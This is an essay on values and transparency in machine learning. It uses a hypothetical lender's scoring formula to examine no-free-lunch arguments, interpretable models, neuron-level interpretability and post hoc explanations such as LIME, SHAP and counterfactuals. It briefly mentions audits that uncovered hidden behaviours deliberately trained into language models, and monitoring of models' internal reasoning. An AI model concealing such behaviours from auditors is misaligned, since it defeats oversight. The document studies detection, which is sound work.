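Critics can say that examples like Ambien show only that scientists are imperfect, or that values matter only in fields with obvious practical stakes. To avoid both objections, the philosopher Ravit Dotan uses an argument based on the no-free-lunch theorem in the summary of her conference talk, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* (2018). David Wolpert and others developed the theorem, a mathematical result about all learning algorithms, in the 1990s.

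Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. One method might be to guess "tasty" every day. Another might be to guess "tasty" on the first day and then repeat whatever happened the day before. The two methods make these numbers of mistakes:

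| Actual history | Always "tasty" | Same as the day before |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Each method makes 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. It makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in each of three histories, two in each of another three, and is wrong every day in the last. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. Averaged over every possible history, no method beats guessing at random.

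Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another. Simplicity and the other epistemic virtues don't help, because the usual reason for trusting them is that they lead to accurate theories. She argues that non-epistemic values are the natural way to choose between theories in any subject, even for a perfect scientist.

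The argument is weak because it counts all eight histories equally, which assumes that after any number of tasty breakfasts, the next is still as likely to be bad as good. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so all methods unsurprisingly do equally well. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the theorems cover more than this case. Loosely speaking, as many ways of weighting the possible worlds favour one method as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that it has the same problem, because it counts all the weightings equally, and nobody has justified that either.

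They defend a weaker result, which needs no averaging, that every method using only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. A lender's program that assumes risk rises with debt will work in most towns but may fail in one where the biggest debtors are newly qualified doctors who always repay. Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias, a term that doesn't imply prejudice. The weaker result is enough to show that every learner needs assumptions, but it leaves open whether those assumptions have to be social values.

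### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft substantially revised in December 2025, Tom Sterkenburg argues that Johnson and Dotan move too quickly from the claim that learning algorithms need assumptions to the claim that they carry values. Of Ward's four senses of "value-laden", he considers only motive and justification, because any algorithm in real use obviously has social causes and effects. His question is therefore narrower than Nyrup's, whose definition concerns effects. Sterkenburg separates a general learning rule from the assumptions about a particular subject that it needs as an extra input, then looks for epistemic reasons for both at three levels, from abstract theory to working software.

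**Bayesian inference.** A Bayesian learner starts with a probability, called the prior, and updates it on new evidence. For a borrower who has made a late payment, the calculation is:

P(default given late payment) = P(late payment given default) × P(default) / P(late payment)

Suppose that 60% of people who default have paid late before, compared with 20% of people who repay. If an applicant has paid late, a lender whose prior probability of default is 10% should raise it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. A lender who starts at 30% should raise it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. Both lenders use the same rule and evidence, and no neutral prior exists to settle which estimate is right.

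Sterkenburg argues that a prior can still be an honest attempt to describe the facts. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a single sample. Her assumption goes beyond the data, but it is a belief about crystals, and calling it a value assumes what has to be shown. Philosophers also give general arguments for the Bayesian approach. One is that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because people whose beliefs break those laws will accept sets of bets on which they are certain to lose. Other arguments, some of which extend this one, support the rule for updating beliefs.

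He also questions the appeal to Hume. He argues that if no assumption about the future has an ultimate justification, social values can't provide one either, since that would solve Hume's problem. This seems correct, because deciding what kind of society it wants doesn't tell a lender whether debt predicts default.

In practice, however, few people can express all their beliefs as a probability distribution. Statisticians often use standard priors because computers can handle them, a reason unrelated to whether the priors are true.

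**Supervised classification.** Here a program learns from labelled cases, and the basic rule is to choose, from a given class of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Statistical learning theory supports this rule with a guarantee. If the class is limited enough and there are enough cases, then with high probability:

true error of the chosen model ≤ lowest true error in the class + a small margin

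True error means the probability of misclassifying a new case. The guarantee is relative to the class of rules allowed. If the lender allows only rules of the form "refuse anyone who owes more than some amount", the program will probably find a cutoff close to the best one, but even the best cutoff may predict repayment poorly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise says that general learning rules can be justified relative to a model class, but that no class has an absolute justification.

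Simplicity therefore plays a different role here than in Johnson's argument. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee, so an engineer can prefer it as a proven means to accuracy without treating simplicity as a value in itself. But the Ambien case shows the limits of this defence. A model that allows only one dose for everyone can be estimated from fewer patients, but if most of them are men, the dose can work well on average and still be bad for women.

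Sterkenburg also finds non-epistemic reasons at this level. The guarantee assumes that all cases come independently from the same unchanging source. Theorists adopt this assumption partly because it makes the mathematics easier. For a lender, this assumption means that next year's applicants will be like last year's, which may be false if the main employer in D closes.

Ratti argues in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* that assuming the future will resemble the past raises an ethical problem of its own when the predictions are about people. The assumption does no harm when biologists classify DNA sequences, but people reflect on their past and try to change. Better data or a different performance measure won't remove this problem, so Ratti sees it as a possible reason not to use machine learning at all in some settings. The worry is reasonable in the case of a borrower who defaulted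 years ago and has since put her finances in order. But human loan officers also judge people by their records, and a 30% risk of default doesn't imply that a borrower is bound to default again.

**Digit recognition.** Sterkenburg's last case is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. They trained a neural network on zip code digits from mail handled by the Buffalo, New York, post office. They designed it to look for the same small features, such as edges, all over the image, because a feature that helps in one place probably helps elsewhere. This also reduced the number of parameters the network had to learn. Both decisions had epistemic motives. Looking for the same features everywhere used knowledge about shapes, and reducing the parameters followed the theory's advice to limit the class of models.

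Other decisions did not follow from anything the team knew about digits. The training method adjusts a network in small steps, so it needs a loss function that changes smoothly. A simple count of errors doesn't change smoothly, so the team used squared error. They also had to choose random starting values and the mathematical function that each unit computes. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Wendy Parker. He concludes that turning a theory of learning into working software inevitably involves judgements of this kind.

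This conclusion is weaker than Johnson's. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. He also admits that his focus on the learning step is artificial, because a choice such as the loss function is partly a decision about what problem to solve, and social considerations can influence that decision.

A choice made purely for technical convenience can still have social effects. Suppose ten past borrowers look identical in the lender's records, nine repaid in full, and one cost the lender 10,000. For the next applicant like them, a model that minimises squared error will predict a loss of 1,000, the average, while a model that minimises absolute error will predict 0, the median. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted loss above 500, it will reject the applicant under the first model and accept her under the second. By Nyrup's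 definition, the choice of loss function is value-laden, even if the engineer chose squared error only because it was easier to compute.

### From hidden assumptions to named choices

If Johnson is right, a developer who says "we just picked the most accurate model" hasn't fully answered a question about values, because they haven't explained which errors counted and for whom. But a lender that told applicants its whole algorithm was value-laden would give them nothing they could use. Sterkenburg's analysis is more helpful because it identifies particular choices and the different kinds of reasons behind them.

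Those reasons call for different checks. If a developer allowed only models in which risk rises with debt, because she believes borrowers behave that way, a statistician can test the belief against repayment records. If she chose squared error for convenience, someone can retrain the model with another loss function and count how many decisions change. If she weighted a bad loan four times as heavily as a wrongful refusal, people can argue about the ratio. If she describes all three choices only as technical settings, it is hard to know which check to ask for.

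Naming assumptions also improves the results. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that scientists who try to let data "speak for themselves" still rely on assumptions, and that suppressing those assumptions can lead them to mistake arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries.

However, developers can disclose only the choices they notice. The researchers who tested Ambien might have disclosed every decision they remembered making without mentioning that they had treated men as the standard case. Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, modelled on the boards that oversee research on human subjects. Such a board could include members who would ask how the drug, or the lender's model, works for people the developers had not considered.

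## Inspecting the model itself

A board member who suspects that the lender's software mistreats some applicants will probably ask to see the model. The lender could hand over the model's formula, its program code, or a record of what the program did with one application. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, treats these as different forms of transparency and argues that having one doesn't guarantee having the others. She focuses on the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, which Burrell traced to machine learning at scale.

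### Algorithm, code and run

**Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the rules that turn inputs into an output. In the lender's case, anyone who has the formula can see the weight on district, and that two applicants with the same finances can get different decisions because of their addresses. Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one it produces. A lender that says "we ran a regression on ten years of loans" has described only the learning algorithm, and nobody could tell from this that the algorithm it produced deducts 12 points for living in D.

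The algorithm that runs may also differ from the one people think they have. Climate models grow over decades as scientists join separate models of oceans, clouds and ice, and add kludges, which are fixes that have no theoretical basis but stop the combined model from breaking. Suppose the lender's program used to crash when an applicant left the debt box blank, so a programmer made it fill in 20. An applicant outside D who earns 50, owes nothing and leaves the box blank would then score 45 instead of 65, and the lender would refuse her because of a rule that isn't in its formula.

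**Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The formula deducts 12 points for an address in D, but the code might check only the first three characters of the postcode, which D shares with a few streets in the next district, so people on those streets would lose 12 points too. Errors like this can go unnoticed for years in software that experts use every day. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, compared the results of the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. An auditor could similarly recalculate a few thousand past scores from the formula and look for any that differ from the program's.

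**Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. In Creel's hardware example, cosmic rays can flip single binary digits in the data stored on a telescope carried by a balloon. A debt of 10 is 01010 in binary, and flipping the first digit turns it into 11010, which is 26, so the applicant who should have scored 55 scores 39. The formula and code are correct, and only a record of the run would show the corrupted field. Clerks cause the same kind of error far more often by typing an extra zero.

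Creel also places one source of bias here. Tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend often use the number of past arrests, which racially skewed policing distorts. Finding this problem requires knowing how people collected the data and how the software uses it, because the problem isn't visible in the algorithm or the code. For a learned model, that means examining the run that trained it as well as the run that scored the applicant. The lender's training records might show that most of the failed loans in D carried unusually high interest rates.

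Under some definitions, a model is transparent if a person could step through its calculation from input to output. Creel objects that someone who follows the calculation for one input learns little about how the program handles others. An applicant who receives her own sum, 40 + 25 − 10 − 12 = 43, can check every step and still not know what the program does with blank boxes. An engineer could trace how thousands of units in a neural network respond to one input and still lack functional transparency, because she might not know how much each unit contributed or why the classification was correct.

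### The case for models that people can read

One way to get functional transparency is to use a model simple enough to follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. According to Emily Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Rudin argues that developers should always use interpretable models of similar accuracy instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions, partly because the methods for explaining opaque models can mislead. For example, a map highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most can look the same for several different classifications.

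People disagree about how often such models exist. Rudin's favourite example involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions and whose maker keeps the algorithm secret. On records from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Simple, accurate models may exist for other data too, because many rules can fit the same records about equally well and some of them may be simple. This isn't guaranteed, and the argument works best for tables whose columns already mean something to people. The inputs to a skin-cancer classifier are pixels, and nobody could write a short, accurate rule about individual pixels.

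A project on pneumonia seems at first to support the other side. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and let the others recover at home. Sullivan (2022) recounts in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that the most accurate model was an opaque neural network. But a more readable model, trained on the same data, contained a rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. The rule held in the data because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned something similar and did not put it into use.

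The network's lead in accuracy was therefore less useful than it seemed, because the network was best at predicting who would die after hospital treatment, while the hospital needed to know who would be safe without that treatment. The readable model had the same flaw, but a doctor could spot it by reading the rules. The doctor needed medical knowledge to do so, since the model contained nothing about why asthma patients survived.

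Sometimes the readable model will be less accurate. Suppose a neural network gets 700 of 10,000 loan applications wrong and the best readable formula gets 800 wrong. High stakes strengthen the case for a model people can check, but they also strengthen the case for the network, because they make the hundred extra mistakes worse. Rudin's argument avoids this problem only where accuracy is similar. Elsewhere, someone has to make a value judgement about how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a model that people can challenge.

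### What a readable model leaves out

The three rules about arrest are short enough to memorise, but reading them doesn't reveal whether the arrest records behind them are biased.

The lender's formula has this limitation too. Suppose the lender trained its model to predict which accounts its staff would send to debt collectors, and that staff did so after one missed payment in D but three elsewhere. The 12-point deduction might then reflect the staff's habits. The label was a column in the training data and doesn't appear in the finished formula.

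A reader can also miss which group a term affects. The formula includes an address in district D but doesn't show that most minority applicants live there. If the lender replaces the district with the bank branch, even a reader who knows where minority applicants live could overlook the connection between the branch and those applicants.

A model also does not contain the reasons for choosing its target. One lender might predict defaults within twelve months because its records go back no further, and another because its managers' bonuses depend on annual losses, yet their formulas could be identical. A full printout of the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown which insurance claims raised a patient's score, but not why its makers chose to predict spending rather than illness.

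A reader may know why a term in a model predicts the outcome without knowing whether using it is acceptable. Sullivan compares COMPAS with an imaginary tool for predicting cancer, and supposes that both use postcodes. The two models could give the postcode the same weight. Living in a certain area raises the risk of arrest because of how police work there, and the risk of cancer because of an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably order extra screening because of a patient's postcode, or because of what happened to the patient's identical twin. A prisoner who is refused parole for either reason can object that what matters is what he himself would do.

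### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan concludes more broadly that the problem with an opaque model is often a lack of evidence connecting it to the world, rather than its hidden workings. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. She compares the Stanford skin-cancer classifier with an about equally opaque neural network, published by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski in 2018, that classifies people as gay or straight from photographs of their faces. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance matters for diagnosing melanoma, so the skin classifier fits into existing knowledge. The supposed link between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so the other network explains much less, even when it classifies people accurately.

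The lender has to look beyond the model to find out whether people in D default more often than people elsewhere with the same income, debt and loan terms. If the difference disappears once the comparison includes interest rates, the deduction penalises applicants for the expensive loans that earlier borrowers were offered, which the lender could not learn by inspecting the number 12.

The evidence may also need checking. Sullivan describes a study of racial bias in US police stops in which the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested asking drivers their race, or having someone else judge it from licence photographs. Choosing between these methods involves deciding what race should mean for this purpose, and the choice could change the estimate of bias.

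Sullivan also argues, on the grounds of inductive risk, that the more harm a mistaken model could do, the stronger the external evidence has to be and the more people need to know about how the model works. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination throughout the world, so she sets a higher standard for the face network than for the skin classifier, and a much higher one than for a program that reads handwritten digits. Closer inspection of the face network did matter. Wang and Kosinski wanted to support a hormonal theory of sexual orientation that involved facial shape, but maps of the important areas showed that the network placed a lot of weight on make-up and hairstyles. By the same reasoning about risk, a lender needs better evidence and a better understanding of its model when deciding on mortgages than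 when setting a small overdraft limit.

The ruler problem complicates Sullivan's first claim. The medical evidence about moles was good, but the Stanford classifier was partly responding to rulers. Evidence about moles supports a classifier only to the extent that the classifier relies on moles, and finding that out requires looking inside it or experimenting on it. Sullivan assumes that existing techniques can usually identify the features a model relies on, but accepts that they may not be reliable enough for high-risk uses. She is also writing about when scientists can use a model to understand something, not when a lender may use it to turn people down. But the case for more evidence when errors do more harm seems at least as strong for the lender, since its mistakes harm the applicants it refuses.

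### How much of a large model people can read

A lender that uses a large language model to assess applications has no short formula to inspect. The model contains billions of numbers, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what they do. Much of this research in 2026 concerns neurons, small units that each combine incoming signals into a single number and pass it on. For years, most specialists thought individual neurons were a poor place to look because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

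In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this view was largely mistaken. He counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these signals have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a signal has to be before researchers ignore it.

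His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. The result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy for an auditor's purposes. The description "addresses in D" could pass it even if the neuron responded to every address in the city.

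Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promoted the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts.

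A model can be hard to understand even when its parts can be described. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The connections between parts can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a strong connection can join two understandable components that never work together in practice. An auditor who found such a connection between "lives in D" and "will default" could easily mistake it for proof of discrimination.

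Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate methods for monitoring their internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

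Some newer tools could already help auditors look for bias. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another's internal activity into text, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that text. The descriptions can reveal traits that the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor could find signs that a lender's model had inferred an applicant's sex from a file that never mentioned it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the auditor would need to confirm the finding another way. She would also need to show that the inference affected the decision.

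She could experiment by identifying neurons that respond to addresses in D, switching them off and running 1,000 past applications again. If 30 refusals become approvals, she has good evidence that those neurons contributed to those refusals, provided that switching them off didn't disrupt the model in some other way. Other neurons may carry the same information, so the address may have affected more than 30 people, and finding no change wouldn't clear the lender. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Researchers had deliberately trained those behaviours into the models, whereas a lender's bias may come from thousands of ordinary records.

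The auditor might also look for neurons that represent ethnicity and find that none of them affects any decision. The lender's original formula would pass the same test, since it doesn't use ethnicity, yet it takes four times as many points from the average minority applicant as from the average majority applicant.

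## Explanations computed after the decision

An auditor can switch off neurons only if the lender cooperates, and the results would mean little to a refused applicant. Post hoc explanations are easier to get. A separate program takes one application, makes altered copies of it, runs the model on each copy, and uses the outputs to compute an explanation of the original decision. This lets the lender use as complex a model as it likes and keep the details secret, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists among the attractions for businesses.

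The two main types are feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, and counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. They can be compared on one refused applicant, who has an income of 44 and a debt of 6 and lives in D. She scores 40 + 22 − 6 − 12 = 44, six points below the threshold.

### A number for each input

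Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known attribution methods, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply close to a single case, as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a document or greying out patches of a photograph.
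2. It runs the original model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original case.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs.

If *f* is the original model and *g* the simple one, the program looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ weight(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + complexity of *g*

where the sum runs over the copies *z*. The user sees only the terms of *g*. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, a doctor might see that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

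The other well-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a credit decision, the team members are the inputs, and what they share out is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average, as if nobody knew anything about the applicant, then adds her details one at a time and records how the expected score changes. The change can depend on the order in which the details arrive, so the method averages over all possible orders:

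φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes *i*. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Suppose another lender deducts 12 points only from people who both live in D and owe more than 5. Half of all applicants meet each condition, and the conditions are independent, so the average deduction is 3. For someone who meets both, adding the address first raises the expected deduction from 3 to 6, and then adding the debt raises it to 12. The address therefore accounts for 3 points and the debt for 6. If the debt is added first, the two figures swap. Averaging the two orders gives each input 4.5 points.

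Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three, so LIME and Shapley values can give different contributions for the same case.

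The original lender's formula is a plain sum. If the inputs vary independently, the order doesn't matter, and each attribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average income is 40, the average debt is 5 and half of all applicants live in D. The average score is then 40 + 20 − 5 − 6 = 49, and the refused applicant's attributions are:

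- Income: 0.5 × (44 − 40) = +2
- Debt: −1 × (6 − 5) = −1
- District: −12 × (1 − 0.5) = −6

These take the score from 49 to her 44. Compared with the average applicant, she lost six times as much because of her address as because of her debt, though she may have assumed that her debt was the problem.

The list attributes nothing to ethnicity because ethnicity isn't an input. Anyone who checked the list only for ethnicity would find no fault with this decision, even though 80% of minority applicants live in district D. Readers of the list, like readers of the formula, will recognise district as a proxy for ethnicity only if they know where most minority applicants live.

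An auditor who knew applicants' ethnicity could add it to the list, but the result would depend on how v(S) is calculated. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score among people who share the known details. Under this definition, learning that an applicant belongs to the minority raises the expected deduction for district from 6 points to 9.6, even though the model ignores ethnicity. If she belongs to the minority, and income and debt are unrelated to district and ethnicity, she gets −4.2 for district and −1.8 for ethnicity. A majority applicant with the same finances and address gets −7.8 for district and +1.8 for ethnicity, although both score 44. These expectations are hard to compute, so many programs assume that all inputs vary independently. Ethnicity then gets zero again, because the assumption removes the correlation that makes district a proxy for ethnicity.

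### The nearest case with another outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a different kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They suggest telling people which facts would have had to be different, without describing the model at all. A refused applicant might learn that she had an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an input *x′* that is close to the applicant's actual data *x* and produces the desired output *y′*. It minimises

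λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + distance(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the typical gap between people's values and the median, so a change of 5 counts for more in an input that hardly varies than in one that varies widely. This measure also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

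One test of the method used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, the program looked for changes that would produce an average prediction. With a cruder measure of distance, it proposed impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a measure based on median absolute deviation (MAD), it changed only the exam score for the three white students. For the two Black students, it also changed their race to white, showing that the model depended on race.

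For the lender's refused applicant, any one of three changes would be enough:

- An income of 56 instead of 44 gives 40 + 28 − 6 − 12 = 50.
- A debt of 0 instead of 6 gives 40 + 22 − 0 − 12 = 50.
- An address outside D gives 40 + 22 − 6 = 56.

Suppose the MAD is 10 for income, 6 for debt and 0.5 for district, coded as 1 inside D and 0 outside. The distances are then 12/10 = 1.2 for income, 6/6 = 1 for debt and 1/0.5 = 2 for district. Debt has the smallest distance, so the lender writes that it would have approved her if she had no debt. This is true, but it leaves out the district rule, so she can't know that the lender would also have approved her, with six points to spare, if she had lived across the district boundary.

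If debts varied less among this lender's customers, with a MAD of 3, the distance for debt would be 2 and the letter would mention income instead. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with two lenders. An extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, and nothing about the applicant determines which scale is right.

They identify several other assumptions behind the idea that such a statement will help the person who receives it:

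- She can change one input and leave the rest alone. Someone who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment. If the lender counts that too, she may be refused again, and nothing in the first letter would have warned her.
- A short distance in the data means little effort. Paying off 6,000 is easy for a person with savings and may be impossible for one who supports a sick parent.
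- Only the loan matters. It would be foolish to turn down a job with better health insurance in order to build up a longer record with the current employer.
- Moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model could favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so someone who overshot would be worse off. The lender may also retrain the model before she reapplies.
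- There are only two outcomes. Lenders also set interest rates, and a lender could describe the way to an expensive loan without mentioning that a cheaper one was possible.

A lender could deal with some of these problems by learning more about each applicant, but it would have to collect details of her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would invade her privacy to respect her choices.

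The method has a more basic weakness as a test for bias. It identifies what is easiest to change, and ethnicity, age and sex are among the hardest things to change. Researchers who want practical advice exclude impossible changes, which is sensible for that purpose but removes evidence needed to detect discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant might come to believe that the decision depended on things she controlled. They contrast such explanations with the "principal reasons" that US credit law has long required lenders to give. One officially suggested way to find these reasons is to identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant's score. For the applicant from D, that factor is her district.

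Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and a letter with all three counterfactuals would show the district rule. The obstacle is partly commercial, because an applicant who sees all three can work out that the lender treats 2,000 of income as equivalent to 1,000 of debt, and enough such statements would reveal the whole formula.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in the logic of such explanations. It divides them into necessary reasons, which are short but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Loosely, the refused applicant has no necessary reason, because no single input has to change. She has many sufficient reasons, including an income of 50 with a debt of 3. Someone has to choose among them, and unless a rule prevents it, the lender can choose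 the one that suits its interests.

### Several correct accounts of one refusal

The methods described so far can already give five different accounts of the same score:

| Method | Setting | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Compared with all applicants | Income +2, debt −1, district −6 |
| SHAP | Compared with applicants from D only | Income +2, debt −1, district 0 |
| SHAP with ethnicity added | Expected scores reflect who lives where | Income +2, debt −1, district −4.2, ethnicity −1.8 |
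| Counterfactual | MAD of debt is 6 | Approved with no debt |
| Counterfactual | MAD of debt is 3 | Approved with an income of 56 |

The second row assumes that applicants from D have the same average income and debt as everyone else. Applicants from D have an average score of 43, and since they all live in D, district explains none of the difference between 43 and 44. A branch manager in D who compared the applicant only with local customers could get this result without meaning to hide anything. Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once somebody has decided how to fill in the missing details, which includes choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

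Non-uniqueness is one of three objections to post hoc explanations that Babic and Cohen (2023) make in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Every row of the table is still correct, because each answers a slightly different question. But an applicant normally receives only one row and isn't told which question it answers.

LIME adds another setting, the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model adds half a point for each thousand of income up to 50,000 and nothing above that. For an applicant who earns 44,000, a line fitted to incomes of 40,000, 44,000 and 48,000 has a slope of 0.5 points per thousand, while a line fitted to 24,000, 44,000 and 64,000 has a slope of about 0.33. Wachter and colleagues point out that local models have to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases they cover, and that their estimates of an input's importance can vary widely even when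 there is only one input. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that lay people can use such explanations without knowing these limits.

An accurate local explanation can still mislead people about other cases. Suppose a model deducts 12 points for living in district D, but only from applicants with incomes below 60. For a resident of D who earns 90, a local explanation correctly gives district no weight. If she sits on the lender's ethics board and has her own application explained, she may conclude that the model doesn't use district. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be faithful near one case without being faithful to the whole model.

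With images, a further problem is that a program can often reverse a classifier's decision by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to see. A photograph of a mole altered this way is technically the nearest case with a different outcome, but a doctor learns nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better describe which altered images are realistic.

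### From one applicant to a group

The applicant's attributions can't show whether the town has an ethnic disparity, because they would be the same in a town without one. Suppose half of all applicants still live in D, but the two ethnic groups are spread evenly across the districts. Each group then loses an average of 6 points, and the 7.2-point gap between them disappears. The applicant from D still gets +2, −1 and −6, because her attributions depend only on her own file and the overall averages, neither of which has changed.

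Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the best tools for finding systematic bias are probably large-scale statistics, and that it is unclear whether explaining individual decisions can help at all. They add that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, as it did for the Black law students, the decision depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. For example, the three white students' explanations never mentioned race, even though they came from the same network.

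Changing only the applicant's ethnicity would not affect the lender's decision, since ethnicity isn't an input. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter test that also changes whatever else would have been different if the applicant's ethnicity were different. To apply it to the lender, the auditor would need a theory of why minority applicants live in D, and nobody can work that out from one application.

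Combining many explanations with data on ethnicity does reveal the group pattern. The average attribution for district is −12 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −3.6 for minority applicants and +3.6 for majority applicants, and the difference is exactly the 7.2-point gap. This is an advantage over comparing scores alone, because attribution traces the gap to one input. But it requires the same group data as a comparison of outcomes, and an individual applicant doesn't have those data.

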